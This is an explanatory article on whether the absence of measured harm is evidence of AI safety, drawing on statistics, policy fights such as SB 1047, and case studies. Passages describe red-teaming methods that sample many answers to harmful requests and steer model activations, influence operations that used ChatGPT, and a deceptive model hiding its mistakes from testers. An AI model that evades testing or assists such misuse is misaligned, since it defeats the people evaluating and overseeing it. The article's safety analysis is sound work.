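# Absence of measured harm as evidence of safety in debates about AI risk

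## What is the argument from no measured harm, and who makes it?

The argument from no measured harm is that, because nobody has measured a serious harmful effect of some kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system, the risk is small or governments need not act on it yet. People often make this argument in debates about whether to regulate AI. Since 2024, members of the US Congress, a venture capitalist and a prominent economist have all made it or one close to it, usually while opposing a particular law or proposal.

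In this debate, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Misuse is the use of a model to do harm on purpose, for instance to break into a computer network or make a pathogen. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account bans that stop a model from helping with misuse. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. If a chatbot gives a novice the same laboratory instructions as a web search, there is no uplift, even if the instructions look alarming. Marginal risk is the risk to society that an AI system adds beyond existing technology such as web search.

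### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody has measured a serious harmful effect from this kind of AI.
2. If there were a serious effect, somebody would have measured it by now.
3. So the risk is small.
4. Costly action needs evidence of a serious risk.
5. So governments should not act yet.

The claim that the risk is small depends on the premise that somebody would have measured a serious effect, which people who use the argument rarely state. Without that premise, the lack of measured harm may only mean that the methods were poor. How much a failure to find harm should lower an estimate of the risk is a question of probability and, for experiments, of statistical power (the chance that a study finds an effect of a given size if that effect exists).

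The argument has a factual conclusion, that the risk is small, and a practical one, that governments should wait. A person can accept either without the other. Someone who thinks the risk is small may still want action because the measure costs little or the possible loss is enormous, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. Someone else may oppose action without judging how large the risk is. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" in a statement that ITIF (2026) published. Castro granted that advanced AI "presents real questions" but based the case against a ban on the medical, scientific and economic gains it would forgo. Because Castro weighs harm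 against those gains, new evidence of harm would not by itself answer this objection.

### Three situations that people call "no evidence"

The phrase "there is no evidence" covers at least three states of knowledge.

Sometimes there is no evidence of harm because nobody has looked for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Western research on fairness in AI concentrates on race and gender, while in India caste and religion matter a great deal. A developer who never tests a model for caste bias will have no evidence of caste bias, whether or not the model is biased.

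In other cases, somebody looked for harm with a method that would probably have missed it. Developers can easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, and the model then passes a test for such statements. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained this way still showed subtler biases in the words and associations they used for different people.

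A search for harm is strong if the investigators knew what the harm would look like, looked where it would appear, and used a method that would very likely have caught it. When a strong search finds nothing, that is evidence of safety, at least against harm large enough for the method to detect. For example, searching national employment statistics is a strong test for mass unemployment, but a much weaker one for a slow fall in hiring among junior staff in a few occupations.

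Of the three situations, only the strong search supports concluding that "the risk is small" because "nobody has measured it". People use the same sentence for all three in letters and speeches, so a listener usually has to ask which one the speaker means.

### The fight over SB 1047

The best-documented use of the argument comes from California in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable steps against any such ability they found, and be able to shut down models still in their possession.

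On August 7, 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Lofgren argued that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" from advanced models in the form of mass casualties or weapons, but saw "ample evidence" on discrimination and misinformation. Lofgren added that the bill set requirements "without a sound evidentiary basis" and that the legislature should put it aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On August 15, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" (Roll Call, 2024). Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that there was "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law "at this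 time".

These letters combine two complaints about evidence. The first is that nobody has shown the harm. The second is that nobody has shown the remedy would work, because the standards and tests the bill relied on did not yet exist in usable form. The second complaint is a reasonable objection to a law that ties legal liability to such tests, but it weakens the first. If developers lack the means to confirm that a model could cause a catastrophe, they also lack the means to rule it out, so the absence of findings in 2024 is weak evidence of safety. Almost everyone, including the bill's supporters, also expected mass-casualty events to be rare, so both sides would have predicted none that year.

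Besides pointing to the missing evidence, Lofgren warned in the letters that the bill would discourage companies from sharing their models openly. She and Eshoo also thought that federal control of the physical tools for making weapons would do more good. Both supported the bill's whistleblower protections and welcomed its public reporting requirements. They could consistently doubt the catastrophic risk and still accept some measures against it that imposed little burden.

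Wiener (2024) replied on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, calling the risks "well-documented" and saying that the leading developers themselves acknowledged them. Wiener cited warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and an expert tester who had watched AI tools go "from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". Lofgren had asked for evidence of injuries, whereas this is evidence of what models can do and how fast they improve. Much of the disagreement comes from that difference, which neither of them points out. Wiener also argued that lawmakers who wait for complete standards will "never enact any legislation at all". Four well-known professors had meanwhile written in support of the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective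 regulation of this technology".

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Casper and colleagues list the veto among recent calls for evidence-based AI policy, and Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But in the same message he rejected the argument from no measured harm almost outright. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. Smaller, specialized and possibly more dangerous models would therefore escape it, he argued, and the public might gain "a false sense of security". Wiener, in a statement on the California State Senate website, called any suggestion that the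 bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

After the veto, Newsom asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, as quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

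### Casado and Helberg

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that "AI appears to be tremendously safe" and that lawmakers should leave existing rules alone until "we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, an essay the firm posted on December 16, 2024, Casado cites two fears that he says did not come true. Many people had thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was too dangerous to release, but far stronger models had since been in use for years "with minimal effects on the threat landscape". People had also feared that deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado wrote that "we haven't seen a single meaningful example" of this.

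The essay does not explain how anyone would have seen a meaningful example, so readers cannot judge how thorough the search was. Casado adds that AI now drives cars more safely than people and diagnoses better than doctors. The benefits of these applications are little evidence of what a criminal can do with a different one. The remark about the threat landscape is also out of date. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, reported growing evidence that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks.

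Casado's definition of marginal risk is also narrower than the usual one, requiring "a new class of risk" that demands "a paradigmatic shift in policy". If AI let criminals send ten times as many convincing fraudulent emails, that would be a large marginal risk under the usual definition, but there might be none under Casado's, because email fraud is old. This makes it much easier to defend a claim to have found no marginal risk. Casado has acknowledged an interest in the matter, telling an audience in December 2024, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" (Fortune, 2024).

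Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at Stanford University's Center on Geopolitics and Technology, applied the argument to discrimination by AI systems. Casper and colleagues quote his view that a policy response would be "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist", since "there really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". But there can be a fair amount of evidence without it being "massive", and Lofgren found ample evidence of discrimination. Helberg and Lofgren both opposed new rules but gave opposite accounts of the evidence, which suggests that they were applying different standards of proof.

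### Uses in 2026

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI figures called for action on the economic disruption that AI may cause (Guggenheim 2026, *AI & Tech Brief*). The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, attacked their statement on a Cato Institute podcast. He noted that the US unemployment rate was 4.1 percent and that job openings remained strong, and said "there's no need to act now before you see it". He argued that governments can respond "in real time if and when" the trouble comes.

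This is one of the better versions of the argument, because mass unemployment would show up in official statistics. The host, Ryan Bourne, raised a possible early sign, an apparent decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Cochrane called the evidence anecdotal and suggested other causes, such as poorly chosen degrees. Cochrane's position also needs a premise missing from the five steps, that the harm will be slow and reversible enough for a late response to work. That is plausible for a labor market in which, by Cochrane's figures, about two and a half million Americans lose a job every month and slightly more find one, but much less plausible for an epidemic.

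Marc Hyden used a looser form of the argument in *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, published by the R Street Institute on September 21, 2026. Hyden compares warnings about AI to the supposed Mayan prophecy for 2012, notes that such predictions have failed, and recommends that companies regulate themselves. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction of the end of the world, and because the failure of a calendar prophecy has no bearing on a warning from researchers who work on the systems they warn about. Hyden is also reassured that Anthropic caught foreign adversaries trying to use its AI to build weapons, though others would count that as a measured attempt at misuse.

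### The motive behind it

Still, the argument has a serious motive. Societies have often feared new technologies and been worse off for it. Cochrane cites nuclear power, which vague fears shut off "for a generation", making electricity more expensive and the climate worse, and genetically modified food, whose benefits Europe went without for about as long. Casado points to rules that made things worse, such as compulsory backdoors in encryption, which can weaken the security they were meant to protect. Rules can also protect large companies from small rivals, a worry that Lofgren, Eshoo and Cochrane share across party lines. The harm done by a needless rule is also hard to measure. Nobody records the medicines that researchers would have found without it, so a legislature that counts only recorded harms will overlook this one too.

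Lists of past scares differ depending on who compiles them. Cochrane includes climate catastrophe in a list of exaggerated alarms, but a few minutes later blames the retreat from nuclear power for the fact that "we have a climate problem". Casper and colleagues list tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change as cases where industries called the evidence too thin and the warnings proved right. They quote a cancer doctor's 1965 advice to Congress on smoking, which was to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". They also caution against treating everyone who asks for evidence today as one camp.

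### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Acting too early can entrench "ineffective interventions", but waiting for conclusive data "can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". In an earlier edition of their report, they made a stronger claim about delay, writing that it could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leap suddenly. A California State Assembly committee quoted that edition in its analysis of a later bill.

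Lofgren took the lack of proven harm as a reason to hold back a law, but some AI companies have resolved the same dilemma the other way. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests "could not rule out" that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. Nobody had measured a casualty in that case either, but the companies treated the lack of proven safety as a reason to act.

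## When does finding no harm count as evidence of safety?

Finding no harm is evidence of safety to the extent that the search would have found harm if there had been any. The chance of finding harm that exists is called the detection probability. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, shows exactly how much finding no harm should lower an estimate of risk for a given detection probability.

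### The rule, with an example

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is harmful, searches for the harm and finds none. Suppose also that the search never raises a false alarm, so a safe system always gets a clean result. A harmful system gets one only if the search misses the harm. If p is the probability of harm before the search (the prior) and d is the detection probability, then the probability of harm after a clean result is

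p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the chance that the system is harmful and the search missed it. The denominator adds the chance that the system is safe, which gives the total chance of a clean result.

Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be harmful. A search that catches 90% of harmful systems finds 180 and misses 20, so 20 of the 820 systems with clean results, about 2.4%, are harmful. A search that catches only 10% finds 20 and misses 180, so 180 of the 980 systems with clean results, about 18.4%, are harmful. Both inspectors can truthfully report that they found no evidence of harm, but a clean result lowers the chance that a system is harmful from 20% to about 2.4% in the first search and only to about 18.4% in the second.

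| Detection probability | Probability of harm after a clean result (prior 20%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. Before the search, the odds of harm are 1:4. A clean result multiplies them by 1 − d, so the 90% search cuts them by 90%, to 1:40, and the 10% search cuts them by 10%. If the search also flags safe systems at a rate f, the multiplier becomes (1 − d)/(1 − f). A search that flags safe and harmful systems equally often has a multiplier of 1, so its clean results are no evidence of safety.

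Several weak searches can add up to a strong one. If a harm exists and ten independent searches each have a 10% chance of catching it, together they have a 65% chance. If all ten find nothing, a 20% estimate that the harm exists should fall to about 8%. But if all ten look in the same place with the same method, the last nine add almost nothing.

The probability of detecting harm also depends on the type of harm and how thorough the search was. When a trial reports that a drug caused no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The share of the population covered also matters. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report that they had no burglary with one where only 10% have reported. Neither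 set of reports proves that there were no burglaries, but the first shows that they were rare.

### The slogan about absence of evidence

People who reject the argument from no measured harm often reply that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that this slogan is not literally true, and reads it charitably as saying that absence of evidence is usually not very much evidence of absence. The formula supports his reading. If there are no false alarms and the probability of detecting harm is above zero, finding no harm lowers the estimated probability of harm, though perhaps only slightly.

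Sober also warns against reducing the evidence to what people failed to see. A fossil halfway between two species favors the hypothesis that they share an ancestor. Paleontologists who have found no such fossil but have dug up others must consider those others, because the principle of total evidence requires them to use everything they know. The other fossils may or may not favor separate ancestry. Similarly, "there was no AI catastrophe last year" leaves out most of what people know about the year. They may also know about failed attempts at misuse, or about tests in which models acquired dangerous skills, and an estimate of the risk has to include that evidence too.

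When nobody has looked for harm, the detection probability is zero and the estimate should not change. Scott Alexander writes in the blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors found no study of whether the new coronavirus spread between people and announced that there was "no evidence" that it did, though there was also no evidence that it didn't. Alexander accepts that a low estimate can be correct when evidence is absent. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, it probably doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer. But that estimate comes entirely from the prior. Someone who says AI is safe because nobody has shown otherwise may likewise be relying on a belief that new technologies are usually safe. That belief could be reasonable, but it needs its own defense.

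### Null results and statistical power

A study can look for the right harm and still be unlikely to find it because the study is too small. Chance differences between people can hide a real effect, especially in a small study. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. A null result is one that does not meet this threshold. A study's statistical power is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size.

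In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a one-page note for doctors, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling studies that find no significant difference "negative", as if they had shown that there is no difference. Their main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins, the drug octreotide and sclerotherapy, an injection procedure. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they studied 100 and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Altman and Bland put the chance that a trial of that size would detect the difference the investigators cared about at 5%.

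With the usual 5% significance threshold, a trial of two identical treatments comes out null 95% of the time. This trial would have come out null just as often if the difference existed, so the null result alone was no evidence either way. With 80% power, a common target, a null result would cut a 20% estimate of the probability that the difference exists to about 5%, by Bayes' rule.

Most trials were small. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 null trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. They also show that a series of null results can hide a real effect. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks reached significance, so anyone who went by the majority of trials would have rejected the drugs. When researchers pooled the trials, they found that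 the drugs cut deaths by 22%, a benefit doctors had taken years longer than necessary to recognize.

These are failures to detect benefits, but the same arithmetic applies to harms. Altman and Bland consider it usually reasonable to withhold a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but they question whether missing evidence can justify inaction when public health is at stake. Their 1995 examples of fears being dismissed for lack of evidence included the spread of "mad cow disease" to humans and a link between cot mattresses and sudden infant deaths. Evidence was equally lacking for both at the time. Seven months later, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. An expert inquiry later rejected the mattress theory.

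### How to show that an effect is small

Altman and Bland advise readers to look at the size of an effect and its uncertainty instead of whether it is statistically significant. A 95% confidence interval gives both. It is a range of effect sizes that fit the data, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. The investigators in the octreotide trial called the treatments equal, but the interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points, which most patients would care about a great deal.

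Suppose three studies test whether a chatbot helps people carry out fraud. In the first, the chatbot raises the success rate by 2 percentage points, with an interval from −10 to 14. This null result is compatible with a large increase in fraud. In the second, the increase is again 2 points, but the interval runs from 1 to 3, so the harm is statistically significant and small. In the third, the increase is half a point, with an interval from −1 to 2. Only the third study both fails to find an effect and rules out a large one. A press report of "no significant effect" would not distinguish it from the first.

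An equivalence test formalizes this comparison. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest effect they would regard as unimportant. They start from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the margin, rather than the usual assumption that there is no effect, and see whether the data overturn it. They do this by checking whether a confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. If the margin is 5 points, the second and third studies of fraud pass and the first fails. A non-inferiority test is the one-sided version, used to check only whether the new thing is worse than the old by more than the margin.

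With an ordinary test, a company that wants to report no harm does best with a small, noisy experiment. With an equivalence test, that experiment fails because its interval is too wide, so whoever claims safety has to run a study large enough to show it. This matters for trials of whether chatbots help novices with dangerous laboratory work, which have few participants and widely varying results. The test does not determine how wide the margin should be, which depends on how serious an error would be.

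### The rule of three

Sometimes there is no average effect to estimate, only a bad event that has not happened yet. Surgeons, for instance, may report a series of operations without a single death. If the risk of the event in each operation is r, the chance of n clean operations in a row is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record is the one for which this chance is 5%:

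(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

If n trials produce no harm, and n is above about 30, the 95% upper limit on the risk per trial is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without harm, the limit is 1%. Ruling out a risk of one in a million takes about 3 million such trials.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. No patient in any of the series lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits on the risk of such an outcome still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues called it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend such an operation as the method of choice based on a single series.

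The rule gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. If a surgeon performs 25 operations without a complication, the rule doesn't show that the risk is 12%, only that a risk that high can't be ruled out. The rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk, that the trials are independent, and that observers would notice the event whenever it happened. It works only for events that would not happen if the product were safe. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a safety study of an inhaled painkiller, deals with a case where that last condition fails. With 1,250 patients and no liver problems, the rule would have put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But the investigators expected some liver problems in such patients even without the drug, so they added comparison groups who did not get it. Most harms that people fear from AI, such as fraud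 and computer crime, also happened before AI, so measuring its marginal risk requires comparing how often they happen with and without it.

The rule applies more directly to testing language models, which choose their words partly at random and can answer the same request differently each time. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the exact form of the calculation to bound the chance of a harmful answer to a fixed request. At their chosen confidence level of 99%, the limit after n harmless answers is about 5.3/n. They also show that such a guarantee is narrow. When they gave a model the same request at two settings of "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, they saw no harmful answers at the lower setting and four at the higher one. The harmless answers at the lower setting were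 therefore not evidence of safety for users who could raise it.

Ordinary safety tests often take only one answer to each request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email to trick people out of their banking details. The requests used no special wording to get around the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its single most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 tries, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An automated judge scored the answers, and over so many tries even rare mistakes by the judge would inflate the second figure. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so mistakes probably do not explain most of the increase.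 How much this matters depends on how heavily a model is used. Angell and colleagues point out that a model that answers a million requests a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm each time, will produce on average one harmful answer every day.

Testers can also raise the probability of detecting a harm by targeting it directly, which can justify far more confidence than a much longer search without a target. Angell and colleagues also altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. This method, called importance sampling, let them estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. A tester who collected 500 harmless answers from the original model could claim only that the risk was below 0.6%, which is 60 times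 higher.

### Rare disasters

A clean record is weak evidence of safety when the disaster would be rare even if the danger were real, however carefully people watch. Suppose a type of AI system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people, an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year. Nobody would overlook the disaster, but it has only a 1% chance of happening within ten years, so the detection probability over the decade is also only 1%. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that a system was of this type should still put the chance at 19.8% after ten years without a disaster.

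Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how anyone could confirm that an airliner's critical systems met the usual requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They considered the best possible test result, in which the software runs for some time without failing. For an observer with no prior knowledge, and a failure rate that stays constant, they derived the chance that software with t₀ hours of perfect running will survive another t hours:

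t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give only even odds of another thousand. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have watched a billion already, which is more than 100,000 years. Nine years without failure give 90% confidence in just one more.

An observer who starts with good reasons to trust the software can justify more confidence, but most of that confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants even odds of a million hours without failure but can test the software for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini looked for other grounds for this belief, including a good development process, mathematical proof and experience with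 similar products, and found that each helped but left a gap. British nuclear guidelines addressed the gap by never crediting safety-critical software with a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed other protection as well.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, but that doubts about the tests themselves then became more important. For example, if there is a 10% chance that a test cannot detect the harm, perhaps because its designers looked for the wrong thing, a clean result can lower a 20% estimate of the probability of harm only to 2.4%, even if the test is otherwise perfect. Running the same test a million more times will not lower the estimate further.

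### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman described how NASA had treated earlier successes as proof of safety. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

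The shuttle had flown 24 times before that launch without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record puts an upper limit of about 12% on the risk per flight, so it was compatible with the engineers' figure and with a much higher risk. Supporting the managers' figure from flight records alone would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss. By the end of the program in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

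NASA also had better evidence than its count of successful flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets on several earlier flights. Managers noted that the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the engineers had not designed the rings to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that they did not understand the joint. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has failed, even though the bridge is standing. Feynman compared relying on earlier flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". Sober's point about total evidence applies here, because NASA counted flights with damaged seals simply as successes, and people died as a result.

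Feynman found a similar habit in NASA's assessment of the main engines. US aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman allowed that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly, but asked how well anyone knew that they did. A clean record that depends on a narrow definition of harm raises the same question about whatever the definition leaves out. Casado's definition of marginal risk is narrow in this way, because it leaves out any increase in an old type of crime.

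### When the system keeps changing

All the calculations so far assume that the thing under observation stays the same. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) gives an example in which this assumption fails. A farmer feeds a chicken every day of its life, and each day gives it more reason to expect food the next, but eventually he wrings its neck. More days of feeding would not have helped the chicken predict this, because it did not know why the farmer was feeding it.

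Software often changes in less sinister ways. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Users would have to run the repaired version for a long time without trouble before they could trust it as much as the old one. They can come to trust a series of small improvements if each version stays in service long enough to have its own record and if engineers understand how the parts interact. Littlewood and Strigini also write that a record from one environment could not be used to predict reliability in another, since nobody knew how to measure the difference.

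Frontier models meet few of these conditions. Developers replace them quickly, give them new tools and sell them for new uses, and each new model is meant to do things the last one could not. The absence of measured harm that Casado cited for GPT-2 and the stronger models after it is good evidence about those models and fair evidence about others of similar ability. It is much weaker evidence about a model with abilities they lacked, since the older models may have been harmless because they could not help with an attack.

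An optimist can answer that the record is evidence about the developers and their methods rather than about any one model. Littlewood and Strigini considered that argument too. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who knew nothing beforehand should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe releases that is 90%, which is encouraging if failure means a minor fault, but a 10% chance of catastrophe is alarming. The formula also assumes that the ninth release resembles the first eight, which they thought was probably too generous even for ordinary software.

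### What a good search must be allowed to show

A good search that finds no harm is still some evidence of safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes this point in his essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. His example is Earl Warren, a California official and later Chief Justice of the United States, who testified in February 1942 about the supposed danger from Japanese Americans, whom the government went on to intern. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" because it suggested that they were waiting for the right moment. Saboteurs might wait, but people who are not saboteurs are even more likely to commit no sabotage, so the absence of sabotage was evidence in their favor.

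Yudkowsky calls the general principle conservation of expected evidence. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, published on the online forum LessWrong, defines it as the rule that every expectation of evidence comes with an equal and opposite expectation of counter-evidence. With the 90% search, there is an 18% chance of finding harm, which would raise the estimate from 20% to 100%, and an 82% chance of finding none, which would lower it to 2.4%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, is exactly 20%. An inspector who expected the estimate to rise whatever the search found should have started with a higher one. With the 10% search, there is a 2% chance of a large rise and a 98% chance of a small fall. People who worry about rare disasters should therefore expect to become slightly less worried in most years, and should say so when it happens.

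People who warn about AI can break this rule as easily as Warren did. Anyone who would have counted a failed safety test as evidence of danger has to count a passed one as at least some evidence of safety. If they take every clean result as a sign that the danger is well hidden, no observation could count against their claim, and the evidence gives nobody a reason to believe it. A clean result can still raise the estimated risk if harmful systems are more likely than safe ones to produce it, for example if a deceptive model makes fewer visible mistakes than an honest one. But whoever argues this also has to find a few visible mistakes reassuring.

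Risk estimates based on clean records can also be too cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that analysts who ignore what they already know and report a 95% upper limit, in order to be conservative, may cause worse decisions when others use the figure in further calculations. The paper argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and give a full range of probabilities that draws on all the available information. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that never appeared in trials and were found only after a drug went on sale. Because the rule gives an upper limit, the official frequency of these side effects can be higher than the true one. The same mistake in AI would rank the least studied dangers as the greatest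 because fewer people had looked for them.

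## Which harms are missing from the record?

The detection probability is an average over all harm of a given kind, but some cases are much more likely to be detected than others. The resulting distortion is called a selection effect. If the most serious cases are also the hardest to detect, people can record many small, failed attempts at harm and miss serious harm.

### Misuse that nobody catches

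Covert influence operations, in which people spread political messages while hiding who is behind them, are one example. For some time, the ones OpenAI caught looked weak. In May 2024, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem of getting the material to people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). The next year's cases fitted this view. OpenAI (2025) found that typical tweets from an Iranian operation called STORM-2035 got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. Another Iranian operation it caught had an X account with 157 followers.

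These cases are weaker evidence about influence operations in general than they appear. Suppose 80 of 100 operations are clumsy and 20 are skilled, and investigators catch half of the clumsy ones but only a tenth of the skilled ones. They will catch 40 clumsy operations and two skilled ones, so about 95% of the known cases will be clumsy. Anyone who studies only those cases will underestimate how often such operations work.

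OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes a more successful Iranian operation. The operators had invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. Mina (2026) reports in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that a small Florida newspaper ran an opinion column by one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", warning Americans about the war with Iran.

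The operators reached an audience that earlier operations had lacked by writing for real publications. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, while the operators' own social media comments drew few likes or replies. Not every article had to fool an editor, though. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that one of the fake authors posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site that lets anyone publish there without prior review.

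Experts disagree about how much AI contributed. OpenAI said the operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled a lot more to write text that legitimate outlets would publish. OpenAI's account implies a small marginal risk, and Linvill's implies a larger one. The harm from this documented misuse is still unmeasured, because nobody knows how many articles the same people would have placed without ChatGPT, or whether the articles changed any reader's mind.

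Some skilful misuse is noticed because it succeeds. A fake video that reaches millions of people, for example, will attract fact-checkers. The bias is strongest for misuse that works only while it stays hidden, such as spying, fraud and false identities. It also depends on the operators' habits. In the same report, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation whose operatives had used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors. Linvill said this shortcut "helped get them caught". If they had written their own reports, or run an open model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had much less to find.

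### Harm with no visible link to AI

People can also notice an event without learning what caused it. The Russian operatives wrote that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR, a Peruvian outlet covered one such event. A Polish news report on it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI called this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found. Despite the news coverage, nobody had publicly attributed the event to Russia.

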